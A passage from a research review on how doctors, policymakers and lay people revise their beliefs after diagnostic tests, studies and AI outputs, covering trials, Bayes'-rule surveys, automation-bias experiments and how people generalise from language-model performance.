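Random assignment also does not make confidence accurate. Of the 112 changes of diagnosis in the early group, 107 agreed with the scan, which shows that doctors followed the scan, but they could still have been wrong. This is most uncertain for patients without measurable impairment. Thirty percent of those scanned had amyloid. However, Altomare and colleagues note that the 2021 criteria of an international working group require specific symptoms as well as biological evidence for a diagnosis of Alzheimer's. A doctor could be 90% sure that such a patient has the disease while another expert, looking at the same scan, said that the patient did not yet meet the definition.

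The trial also compared whole three-month periods of care. In that time, a scan can lead to other tests or a longer conversation with the family, and either could affect the doctor's confidence. But the groups had similar numbers of other diagnostic examinations, such as spinal fluid analysis, so extra testing is unlikely to explain the result.

Researchers can get closer to the effect of the result itself by testing everyone and randomly choosing which doctors to tell, as in the florbetapir trial. *1-Year Outcomes of Angina Management Guided by Invasive Coronary Function Testing (CorMicA)* describes a heart trial in which all the patients had the extra tests, but only cardiologists in one group saw the results and could revise the diagnosis. The researchers also know the hidden results, so they can compare doctors who saw a positive result with doctors who were not shown their patients'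 positive results.

*Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* describes a trial design for comparing two tests, in which every patient has both tests and the doctor sees only one result. The researchers can then look separately at patients whose results disagree. Boyle could not do this because each patient in Montreal was assigned to a single scan.

Two newer trials randomise the disclosure of Alzheimer's blood test results. The ADAPT trial in the UK aims to recruit 1,100 patients by March 2027, according to the trial registry ISRCTN (2025). Every patient gives blood for a p-tau217 test, and the doctor can see the result after either 3 or 12 months. Doctors rate their confidence before and after the consultations at 3 and 12 months. *Implementation of AD BBMs* (Duits, Vanneste and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a Dutch trial of 550 patients, with outcomes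 including diagnostic certainty and patient management.

ADAPT's main outcome is the proportion of patients diagnosed with Alzheimer's, which the researchers expect disclosure to raise. Both groups should contain about the same share of people with the disease, so a higher proportion of diagnoses in the disclosure group could mean either that doctors had found cases they would otherwise have missed or that they had diagnosed people who did not have it. The registered outcomes do not include an independent check of the diagnosis that would show which had happened.

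### From changed belief to changed action

In the AMYPAD trial, the large difference in confidence was not accompanied by a similar difference in prescribing. Doctors started or stopped a medication for cognitive symptoms for 15% of the early group, 14% of the late group and 15% of the free-choice group. Boyle's results for the pancreas showed the same pattern, with further testing rather than prescribing as the action measured. Both trials had a proper comparison group, and together they show that a test can change doctors' beliefs considerably without a detectable change in what they do next.

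Doctors may have used the PET result to redirect drugs towards patients with amyloid while changing the same number of prescriptions, so equal rates of change do not prove that the result had no effect on prescribing. In the early group, 31 of the 37 medication changes followed a positive scan. But patients with dementia were the most likely to have amyloid, and the drugs are approved only for dementia, so many of the same people might have had their medication changed without a scan. Most of the late group eventually had a scan, so the researchers could check whether that group's earlier medication changes had also gone mainly to patients with amyloid.

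The results also depend on which actions a trial counts. The AMYPAD analysis counted only drugs and supplements for cognition. Altomare and colleagues point out that European doctors seldom prescribe the main ones for mild cognitive impairment, whereas American doctors often do, so many patients would not have received a prescription however confident their doctor was. The florbetapir trial used a broader measure of management and did find an effect, though it was less than half the size of the effect on diagnosis.

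Drugs that remove amyloid could make the same change of belief matter more in practice. However, Altomare and colleagues cite estimates that only 1 to 12% of memory-clinic patients would have qualified for aducanumab, an early drug of this type.

Heart disease, by contrast, has effective preventive treatment. The SCOT-HEART trial, reported in *CT coronary angiography in patients with suspected angina* (2015), randomly assigned 4,146 patients in Scotland to standard care with or without a CT scan of the heart's arteries. Its main outcome was doctors' certainty, after six weeks, about whether coronary disease was causing the patient's angina.

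| After six weeks | CT and standard care | Standard care alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of coronary heart disease changed | 27% | 1% |
| Planned investigations changed | 15% | 1% |
| Planned treatment changed | 23% | 5% |

Doctors were 1.8 times as likely to be certain about the cause of the angina if the patient had been assigned to CT. Symptoms at six weeks did not differ between the groups. After 1.7 years, there had been 26 heart attacks in the CT group and 42 in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Williams (2025) reports in *Coronary CT angiography guided management of patients with stable chest pain* that the CT group had fewer heart attacks and deaths from coronary disease after five years.

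This is the sequence Fryback and Thornbury described, from changed thinking to changed treatment to better health. The new diagnoses plausibly led to the new treatments, but the trial does not prove this, because it randomised who had a scan, not what their doctors believed. Some doctors may have prescribed a preventive drug because the scan showed narrowed arteries, while remaining as unsure as before about the cause of the pain.

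## Experiments that compare people's revisions with the right answer

Randomised trials can show that a test result changed doctors' beliefs, but not whether each doctor revised by the right amount, because nobody knows what the right probability was for a particular patient. Researchers avoid this problem by writing the case themselves. A participant reads a short description of a patient, estimates the probability of a disease, learns a test result and gives a second estimate. The researchers either state the test's sensitivity and specificity or take them from published studies. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate what each participant's second estimate should have been, given their first. If published studies also show how common the disease is in such patients, the researchers can check the first estimate too.

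### Four cases from primary care

Daniel Morgan and colleagues used this design in their 2021 survey, *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. They recruited 553 American primary care practitioners, of whom just over half were doctors in training. The others were qualified physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They worked on paper, without reference aids, and read four main cases:

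- a 35-year-old smoker with a cough, fever and worsening breathlessness, who has a chest X-ray for pneumonia
- a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors, who has a mammogram for breast cancer
- a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain and no risk factors, who has an exercise stress test for cardiac ischaemia (a poor blood supply to the heart muscle)
- a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating, who has a urine culture for a urinary tract infection

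For each case, practitioners gave three probabilities: one before the test, one if it was positive and one if it was negative. A panel of physicians agreed on the correct ranges, using systematic reviews where they existed. The table gives the practitioners' median answer, with the published range in brackets.

| Disease | Before the test | After a positive | After a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
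| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

All twelve medians are above the published range. The errors also affected treatment. After a positive chest X-ray, 99.6% of practitioners would prescribe antibiotics, but 72.5% would still prescribe them after a negative one. The X-ray would therefore change the prescription for only about 27% of practitioners.

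The urine case is the least convincing of the four. The published probability is close to zero because guidelines now treat bacteria without symptoms as a separate condition from an infection. A practitioner who wrote 80% after a positive culture may have correctly judged that bacteria were present but used an outdated definition of infection.

### The starting estimate and the revision

Implied likelihood ratios separate errors in the starting estimate from errors in the revision. In the pneumonia case, the median practitioner went from 80% to 95% after a positive X-ray, an implied ratio of 4.75, while the published evidence supports about 2.6. For the stress test, the implied ratio was 21, while the evidence supports about 2.3.

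We can then correct one error at a time. Suppose the right starting probability is a third for pneumonia and 2.7% for ischaemia, both near the middle of the published ranges.

| After a positive result | Pneumonia | Cardiac ischaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct start, correct revision | 56% | 6% |
| Correct start, practitioners' revision | 70% | 37% |
| Practitioners' start, correct revision | 91% | 20% |
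| Practitioners' start and revision | 95% | 70% |

For pneumonia, most of the error was already present in practitioners' estimates before the X-ray. A practitioner who started at 80% and revised that estimate correctly after seeing the film would still finish at 91%. For ischaemia, the revision accounted for a larger share of the error, roughly half to three quarters of the total on the log-odds scale, depending on which published figures are right.

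Morgan and colleagues attribute the overestimates after testing mostly to the starting estimates. That explanation fits the pneumonia case well but not the positive stress test.

Practitioners made a different mistake with negative mammograms. The evidence supports a likelihood ratio between 0.05 and 0.24, which would lower a practitioner's estimate from 5% to about 1% or less. The median implied ratio was 1.0, so at least half of the practitioners did not lower their estimate. Among the doctors in training, at least a quarter raised it. Anyone who raised their estimate after both a negative and a positive result broke the averaging rule, however accurate mammography is.

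A median can also match the right answer when few individual answers do. For a positive urine culture, the median implied ratio was 9.0, exactly what the evidence supports. But the middle half of the doctors in training had ratios from 1.9 to 44, so some barely reacted and others reacted several times too strongly.

The survey also included an abstract question about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. Respondents estimated the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. Their median answer was 95%, but the correct answer is about 2%, because out of 1,000 people, the one with the disease tests positive and so do about 50 others.

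Many practitioners seem to have taken the 95% as the chance that any result is correct, which would also explain why the median answer after a negative result was 5%. Base-rate neglect seems less likely, because someone who started from 50% would reach 95% after a positive result but 0% after a negative one, since the test never misses the disease. If practitioners did misread the 95%, they skipped the revision and repeated a number from the question, rather than revising a starting estimate badly.

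### Teaching and presentation

The way researchers describe a test's accuracy affects people's estimates. Armstrong, Spaniol and Persaud (2018), in *Does exposure to simulated patient cases improve accuracy of clinicians' predictive value*, gave 50 family doctors in Toronto, 38 of them residents, information about three tests for a fictitious disease. Each doctor learned about every test twice, once from a set of numbers and once from a series of simulated patients. They then estimated how likely a patient was to have the disease after a positive result, and how likely a patient was not to have it after a negative one.

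| Average error, in percentage points | Numbers | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| After a positive result | 32.6 | 15.9 |
| After a negative result | 24.4 | 11.0 |

Simulated patients halved the errors, but the average error was still large, at 16 points. They probably helped because a doctor who has seen a run of positive results can recall how many of those patients were ill instead of calculating. That would improve the doctor's answers but not their ability to combine a starting estimate with a new result.

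*How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed the research up to September 2013. Five studies found that doctors gave better and faster estimates when they saw counts of people instead of probabilities. Three studies found that likelihood ratios led to more accurate estimates than sensitivity and specificity did, and three found the opposite.

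Ordinary teaching has a weaker record. *A traditionally administered short course failed to improve medical students' diagnostic performance* (2004) states its main finding in its title. Medical schools already teach the subject briefly, but the practitioners in Morgan's survey still made large errors.

Better presentation also doesn't change the starting estimate. In the pneumonia case, it could have lowered the median practitioner's estimate from 95% to 91% at best. Morgan and colleagues think that starting estimates may be easier to improve than revisions, but they note that medical schools have no standard method for teaching them and that doctors can seldom find the figures they need.

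One randomised trial, *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, compared ways of presenting test accuracy but fixed the starting probability at 50%. At that value, a doctor who ignores the starting probability still gets the right answer. The trial could therefore show which format doctors understood best, but not whether any format prevents base-rate neglect.

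### The same accuracy with a different label

An AI system that predicts whether a patient has a disease can be treated as another test. It has a sensitivity and a specificity, and its output should change a doctor's belief in the same way a test result should. To check whether it does, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care doctors six written cases of suspected urinary tract infection in late 2025. As in earlier experiments, the doctors estimated the probability of infection before seeing a test result and again afterward. The new part was that the researchers randomly chose whether to tell each doctor that the results came from a urine dipstick or from an AI tool that used the patient's records.

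Both had the same stated accuracy, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. A positive result should therefore double the odds of infection, and a negative one should divide them by three. The table converts the researchers' estimates into likelihood ratios.

| Result | Supported ratio | Dipstick | AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Negative | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

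Doctors interpreted the dipstick almost perfectly, in sharp contrast to the American survey. They revised their estimates by an average of 18.5 points after a dipstick result but by only 10.9 points after an AI result. About a third of the doctors in the AI group changed their estimates by less than 3 points in most of their cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

Doctors who did use the AI tool reacted to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick, but still gave too little weight to its negative results. Huang and colleagues think medical training explains this. Doctors learn that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but they have no such rule for a new AI tool, even one with the same accuracy figures. The error also affected treatment. Doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their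 minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

The doctors were not as clearly wrong to discount the AI tool as the table implies. The researchers told them to assume that it was clinically approved, but a doctor has years of experience with dipsticks and none with this tool. A doctor who suspects that the stated accuracy won't hold for their own patients should revise less. But such doubts don't easily explain why the doctors who trusted the positive results discounted the negative ones.

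### Radiologists with AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied a harder problem, in which the doctor and the AI look at the same evidence. The paper first appeared in 2023, and the August 2026 version reaches the same main conclusions. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and used a slider to give the probability of various abnormalities. For some readings, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both.

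Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. To compare the same radiologist on the same patient, the researchers ran two further versions:

- 33 radiologists read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI prediction and then with it, as in a before-and-after study.

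The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%.

The average combines helpful and harmful effects. AI predictions helped when they showed high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped when radiologists were uncertain, but did harm when radiologists were already confident, usually correctly, that no abnormality was present.

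Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors. The first, which they call automation neglect, is that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. Automation neglect alone could not make anyone's decisions worse, because moving a belief only part of the way in the right direction still improves it. The second error is that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

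An invented example shows how the errors combine. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 30%. The AI's output would normally carry a likelihood ratio of 4.5, but the radiologist gives it half its proper weight on the log scale, which reduces the ratio to 2.1, and moves to 48%. If the AI's output was based on the same shadow, it adds little information. Its ratio is then perhaps 1.5 and the right answer is 39%, so the radiologist has moved twice as far as they should. If it was based on something the radiologist missed, the full 4.5 would apply and the right answer would be 66%, so moving to 48% would be much too small a revision.

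So a single habit can produce both under-reaction and over-reaction. Huang and colleagues found the same mistake in a simpler form. They told some doctors that the AI tool had already taken the dipstick into account, which made a separate dipstick result redundant. Those doctors revised their beliefs about as much as doctors who were told the AI result and the dipstick were independent. When the AI result was positive and unchanged, adding a redundant positive dipstick almost doubled the rate of prescribing.

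"Accuracy" in the radiology experiment means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of the conditions have no definitive test. If the AI correctly detected something that all five missed, this would count as an error, and a radiologist who followed the AI would be scored as less accurate. The results held up under several other ways of constructing the standard, including one based on the other participants' readings, but these all relied on human readers too.

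### Judging ages from photographs

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports a preregistered online experiment in which 377 Americans looked at 160 photographs of people whose ages were on record and gave the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then received a judgment from an "AI Assistant" that the person was more likely over or under 21, and could change their answer. The experiment produced 60,252 usable pairs of estimates.

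In 78.6% of the pairs, the two estimates were identical. About one in twelve participants never revised, and another 80% revised less than half the time. Accuracy, measured as the share of estimates on the right side of 50%, rose from 61.8% to 66.2%. The AI's accuracy was 76.3%, so participants gained less than a third of what they could have gained by copying it.

The size of the revisions depended heavily on the starting estimate. An "over 21" message should multiply the odds by 2.75, based on the AI's measured accuracy.

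| Starting estimate, before an "over 21" message | Average revised estimate | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 31.8% | 18 |
| About 45% | About 53% | 1.4 |
| 90% or more | Almost unchanged | About 1 |

Participants who strongly disagreed with the AI changed their beliefs much more than its message warranted, and undecided participants changed theirs too little. These results come from averages, so they could reflect a few people changing their minds completely while most didn't change theirs at all. Participants who already agreed with the AI hardly changed their beliefs, though its agreement should have made them more confident.

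The large revisions may have been better than they look. Participants often gave extreme estimates but were right only 62% of the time, so many of those who wrote 2.5% had no good reason to be so confident. Revising an overconfident estimate by a large amount can make it more accurate, even if the evidence that prompted the revision justified only a smaller change.

Kovach and colleagues found that a simple rule predicted the revisions better than an adjusted version of Bayes' rule. Under the simple rule, people treat "more likely over 21" as a claim that the probability is at least 50%. Anyone above 50% keeps their answer, and anyone below it moves part of the way up to 50%. If people think like this, an implied likelihood ratio does not measure how strong they took the evidence to be, because they were checking whether their answer was compatible with the message rather than weighing evidence.

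Half of the participants also learned how accurate the AI was, including how often it was right about people over and under 21. Their revisions were similar to those of the other half. People may not use information about a test's accuracy even when it is stated clearly.

### Following an AI into error

Other research suggests that doctors rely on AI too much. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment with 60 mammograms, in which the AI missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reader found 71% of the cancers without help but only 39% when the AI had missed them. Readers also spent less time looking at the cancers.

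A fall of 32 points is alarming, but it doesn't prove that readers over-reacted to the AI. Anyone who gives a useful test the right weight will do worse when the test is wrong and better when it is right. To tell whether readers trusted the AI too much, researchers have to compare these losses and gains over a realistic mix of cases. A set of 60 mammograms in which the AI errs on 28 is not realistic, and readers who expected ordinary performance had no way of knowing that the AI would be wrong so often.

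### Written cases and real practice

The obvious objection to these experiments is that doctors are judging a written description instead of a patient. Normally they see the patient, look things up and order another test if they are unsure. They may also never think in probabilities. One participant in Morgan's survey said that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine".

The objection most weakens the findings about starting estimates. Many of the American practitioners were residents or worked in academic hospitals, which treat sicker people than the published figures describe. A doctor who reads about a smoker with a fever may picture the last such patient they saw, for whom an estimate of 80% might have been reasonable.

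It could also explain some of the over-reaction to positive results. The survey called every abnormal mammogram or stress test "positive", while real results range from slightly to severely abnormal. A practitioner who imagined a severe abnormality was right to revise by more than the average positive result would justify. But this can't explain why some practitioners ignored a negative mammogram, or why the answer to the abstract question was 95%, since that question gave them no patient to imagine.

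The radiology experiment was closer to normal work. Its participants often read scans remotely in their jobs, and the X-rays came from real patients. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed those patients, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the results. The Danish researchers compared doctors' responses to the written cases with national records, and found that doctors who prescribed more antibiotics in the experiment tended to work in clinics that prescribed more to comparable patients.

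A short experiment can't reproduce the effect of experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lung. The share of AI-flagged clots that the radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. The under-reaction in the Danish experiment, where doctors were using the AI tool for the first time, might therefore shrink with use.

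The hospital records don't show whether the radiologists became better at judging the AI's output or merely more willing to accept it. They contain the radiologists' conclusions but no probabilities, and a radiologist who agrees with the AI may have seen the clot without its help. Patients' death rates did not change, which fits either explanation.

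## Experiments with policymakers and with people judging AI systems

The doctors in these experiments judged the same patient whose result they had seen. Someone who reads an AI evaluation usually has to infer from the tasks in the test what else the system might do. Officials face a similar problem when they read research on a social programme, because the study took place somewhere else. Researchers have recorded officials' beliefs before and after they read such studies. Others have recorded how people's opinion of an AI system changes when they see it succeed or fail.

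### How much weight officials give a study

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, most of them at workshops or offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies. The rest were researchers and staff of development banks and aid agencies.

Respondents imagined a cash-transfer or school-meals programme in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled in school, and estimated how many percentage points it would add to enrolment. They used sliders to spread probability over a range of possible effects, which showed both what they expected and how certain they were. They then saw results from two invented studies and set the sliders again. Policymakers started with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although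 they said they knew less about such programmes.

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, about half of them mayors. Each official estimated how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. Most then learned the result of a real study from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States and gave a new estimate. The officials' initial estimates were optimistic, averaging about twice the gain that Brazilian pupils make in an extra year of high school.

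These beliefs are about the size of an effect, not the probability of a disease, so there is no implied likelihood ratio to calculate. Both teams instead calculated the weight a person gave to the new evidence:

weight = (estimate after − estimate before) / (study's result − estimate before)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the study, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its result. If an official expects 3 points, reads about a study that found 5 and moves to 4, they have given the study a weight of 0.5.

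The Brazilian officials gave an average weight of 0.37 to the first study they saw and 0.26 to the second, but few individual officials were close to these averages. In 28% of cases the estimate didn't change, in 15% it moved away from the study's result, and in 13% it overshot the result. Some of this variation probably comes from the form, which accepted answers only in steps equal to half a year of high school, so a small change in belief could go unrecorded or be recorded as a large one.

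### Good news and bad news

Vivalt and Coville randomly chose whether the invented studies included a result 2 points above or below what the respondent expected. Respondents gave the good news 0.17 more weight than the bad news. The median respondent revised their beliefs as if each study had found an effect 0.23 points larger than it did. When the researchers excluded odd answers by keeping only weights between 0 and 1, the difference in weight fell to 0.08 and could have been due to chance.

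In Brazil, Hjort and colleagues found almost no difference between the weight officials gave to good news and to bad news (0.02, with a margin of error of 0.13). But the two large studies they used had found smaller effects than the two small ones, so bad news usually came from a large study. Officials gave large studies more weight, which could have hidden a preference for good news. When the researchers analysed large and small studies separately, good news got about 0.1 more weight in each group, with margins of error too wide to rule out zero. The two experiments therefore don't clearly contradict each other, since a preference of about 0.1 would fit both.

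### Attention to the margin of error

A study's result is only an estimate. Its confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and a wide interval means weaker evidence. If beliefs and results both follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives the correct weight:

weight = variance of the starting belief / (variance of the starting belief + variance of the study's result)

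Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures uncertainty. If the official's estimate of 3 points and the study's estimate of 5 have the same variance, the weight is 0.5 and the official should move to 4. If the study's standard deviation is twice the official's, its variance is four times as large, the weight falls to 0.2, and the official should move only to 3.4.

Some of Vivalt and Coville's respondents saw narrow intervals and others saw wide ones. The two groups' weights differed less than the formula requires, although this was statistically clear in only one of three analyses. The researchers then simulated how both errors would affect a typical respondent who read six studies. This respondent would expect an effect of 4.5 points when the evidence supported 4.1, and would be 95% sure that the truth lay in a range 2.2 points wide when it should have been 3.2 points wide.

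A follow-up experiment with 877 online workers gave clearer evidence. Participants could spend tokens to see a study's result before guessing a programme's effect, and they won a bonus for a good guess.

| Width of the study's 95% confidence interval | Tokens it was worth | Offer when shown the interval | Offer when shown the sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 points | 39.8 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| 14.3 points | 4.9 | 17.4 | 14.6 |

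Participants offered too little for the precise study and far too much for the imprecise one. They did somewhat better when the researchers described the same precision as a number of people studied. They also offered more for a 99% interval than for the 95% interval of the same result. The two intervals carry identical information, so at least some participants misunderstood what an interval is.

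The Brazilian officials saw sample sizes but no intervals. The Colombian study had 10.9 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. Hjort and colleagues calculated that it should have had 10.9 times as much influence relative to the official's starting belief, but it had only 1.8 times as much.

That benchmark may be too strict. It assumes that a study's result can be off only by chance, but the officials were predicting the effect in their own municipality, and even a very large study in Colombia leaves some doubt about the effect in Brazil. If effects differ between places about as much as the small study's result would vary by chance, the larger study should have 1.8 times the influence, which is what the officials gave it. Vivalt and Coville avoided this problem by telling respondents to treat the new results as repeat studies of the same programme.

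On average, however, the officials gave studies from Colombia and Jamaica no more weight than American ones, even though incomes in those countries are closer to Brazil's. If the officials were thinking about differences between places, they might have preferred the Colombian and Jamaican studies. But some may have thought their municipality had more in common with the United States while others thought the opposite, so their preferences could have offset each other in the average.

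### From belief to policy

Both teams also looked at decisions. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 respondents to divide real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and carried out one randomly chosen person's choice. Respondents who saw results 1 point higher for cash transfers gave cash transfers 7 percentage points more of the money. Those who saw wide intervals gave cash transfers 8 percentage points less. So respondents noticed the intervals and disliked uncertainty, even if they underestimated how much uncertainty a wide interval implies.

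In a separate experiment at a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, Hjort and colleagues tested whether research changes policy. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The 38% of invited mayors who came heard about trials in which such letters had raised payment. The researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later.

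About 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group were using reminder letters. Attending the session raised this by an estimated 10 percentage points, with a margin of error from roughly 0 to 21. The estimate was the same when the researchers counted only answers from finance staff, who had less reason than the mayors to please them. Attendance also moved people's beliefs about what the letters achieve closer to the figure given in the session. In the uninvited group, people's estimates differed from that figure by an average of 7 points, and attendance reduced the gap by a fifth.

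The changed beliefs may not have caused the new policy. Some mayors may have just learned that the letters existed, or started thinking more about unpaid taxes. Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The first experiment does not resolve this, because it concerned a different policy. The researchers recorded beliefs before and after for the children's programme, and adoption for the tax letters, but did not record all three for either policy. The letters were also cheap and uncontroversial, so a mayor needed little conviction to try them.

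### Generalising from one answer to another

A Brazilian mayor reading about Jamaica knows that it is a different place, but it is harder to tell how different two tasks are for an AI system. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this judgement. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then revised their estimate after seeing whether it answered a different question correctly. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests, covering subjects from law to arithmetic.

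For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would make people revise. They collected 18,972 responses in all. The model predicts that people revise more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). People would doubt the AI system's knowledge of metabolism after it made a mistake in chemistry, but they wouldn't change their estimate of its arithmetic after it correctly answered a question about a television comedy.

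These inferences are sensible for a person, but they did not always hold for language models. Participants who saw a correct economics calculation became more confident that a basic arithmetic question would be answered correctly, but Llama 2, a model from 2023, got it wrong. The same model could track which footballers had swapped positions in one puzzle but fail another with almost the same wording.

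Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable system can give worse results in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users realise this and use it only for that. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. Its users see it succeed, assume it can handle all mathematics, and give it elementary calculus too. The second model makes more mistakes than the first, although it can do more, because people trust it with questions it cannot answer.

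The researchers tested eight models of the time for this effect. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when a missed opportunity counted as much as a mistake, but worst when mistakes counted 99 times as much. The researchers took this as a sign that more capable models can create false confidence.

The evidence that GPT-4 ranks last is weak. Scores in the high-stakes comparison ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the expectations came from the small language model's predictions, not from people. Because mistakes were weighted so heavily, each score is close to the average chance people would have given that the model was wrong on questions it did get wrong. This was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for the best-scoring model, so people would have been about equally overconfident about all the models.

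### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make these mistakes because they assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, an error they call human projection. Human difficulty is a good guide when judging a human pupil. Suppose a weak pupil fails an easy problem 20% of the time and a strong one 2% of the time. Failing that problem then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of "weak". If the weak pupil fails a hard problem 90% of the time and the strong one 60%, the ratio is only 1.5, so a teacher is right to worry more about the easy mistake. But if an AI system's mistakes are unrelated to how hard people find the problem, both failures are equally strong evidence that the system is weak.

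Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 school mathematics problems and ChatGPT 3.5, which newer systems have long since surpassed. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people failed it. They asked 911 participants to predict whether ChatGPT would solve a given problem, showed them how it had done on another one, and asked again. A separate group of 222 made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person.

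Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. Difficulty lowered their predictions for ChatGPT about half as much as for a person, but ChatGPT's actual performance was unrelated to how hard people find the problems. Participants also lost more confidence when ChatGPT failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one.

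Experience did not fully correct the error. In a further experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices between a human and the AI and saw the outcome each time. Humans were right on 78% of the problems people find easy and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of both. The best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an anonymous "black box". However, using the AI for everything would still get 66% of answers right, compared with 72% for the best policy, so participants had little to gain from learning when to choose the human.

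The same researchers ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and childcare. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents some of its real mistakes. Every answer was equally useless, but some were understandable misreadings and others were bizarre, like discussing baby food in reply to a question about car seats. Parents who saw the bizarre mistakes lost 80% more confidence in Dewey than those who saw the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw bizarre mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group.

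Dreyfuss and Raux regard this as an overreaction, since Dewey's answers were mostly good. Both kinds of mistakes came from the same chatbot, so neither could be evidence of a worse one. But the parents didn't know how good Dewey was, and they had some reason to react as they did if bizarre mistakes are more common in bad chatbots, which may well be the case. The mathematics experiments are stronger evidence of projection because the researchers had measured how ChatGPT's success varied with how hard the problems were for humans.

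People may project human preferences as well as human abilities onto AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to people's actual choices than to GPT-4o's.

### Reading the score correctly and generalising wrongly

In the experiments on questions and mathematics problems, participants knew whether the AI had answered correctly, but they generalized incorrectly from the problem they had seen to one they had not. A regulator reading an evaluation could make the same mistake.

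Suppose two regulators both think there is a 30% chance that a new system can find security flaws in a small program, and a test then proves that it can. They are mainly concerned about whether it could break into a company's network, which nobody has tested. Suppose also that half of the systems of this kind that can find the flaws could break into the network, compared with 10% of those that can't. The first regulator knows this, but the second is thinking of human hackers, for whom the two skills nearly always go together.

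| Estimated chance that the system could break into a network | First regulator | Second regulator |
|---|---|---|
| If it can find the flaws | 50% | 90% |
| If it can't | 10% | 2% |
| Before the test | 22% | 28% |
| After the test | 50% | 90% |

Both regulators fully accept the result and revise their beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The second is wrong only about how the two abilities are related. Asking them about the tested task would not reveal the error, because both would go from 30% to 100%. The averaging rule and Augenblick and Rabin's check would not reveal it either, because they test whether a person's beliefs are consistent with each other, and the second regulator's beliefs are. To find the error, researchers need to know how systems perform on the second task, as Vafa and colleagues did for their questions.

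The error could also make a regulator underestimate the risk. If the system had failed the first test, the second regulator would have put the chance of a network break-in at 2%, when it was really 10%.

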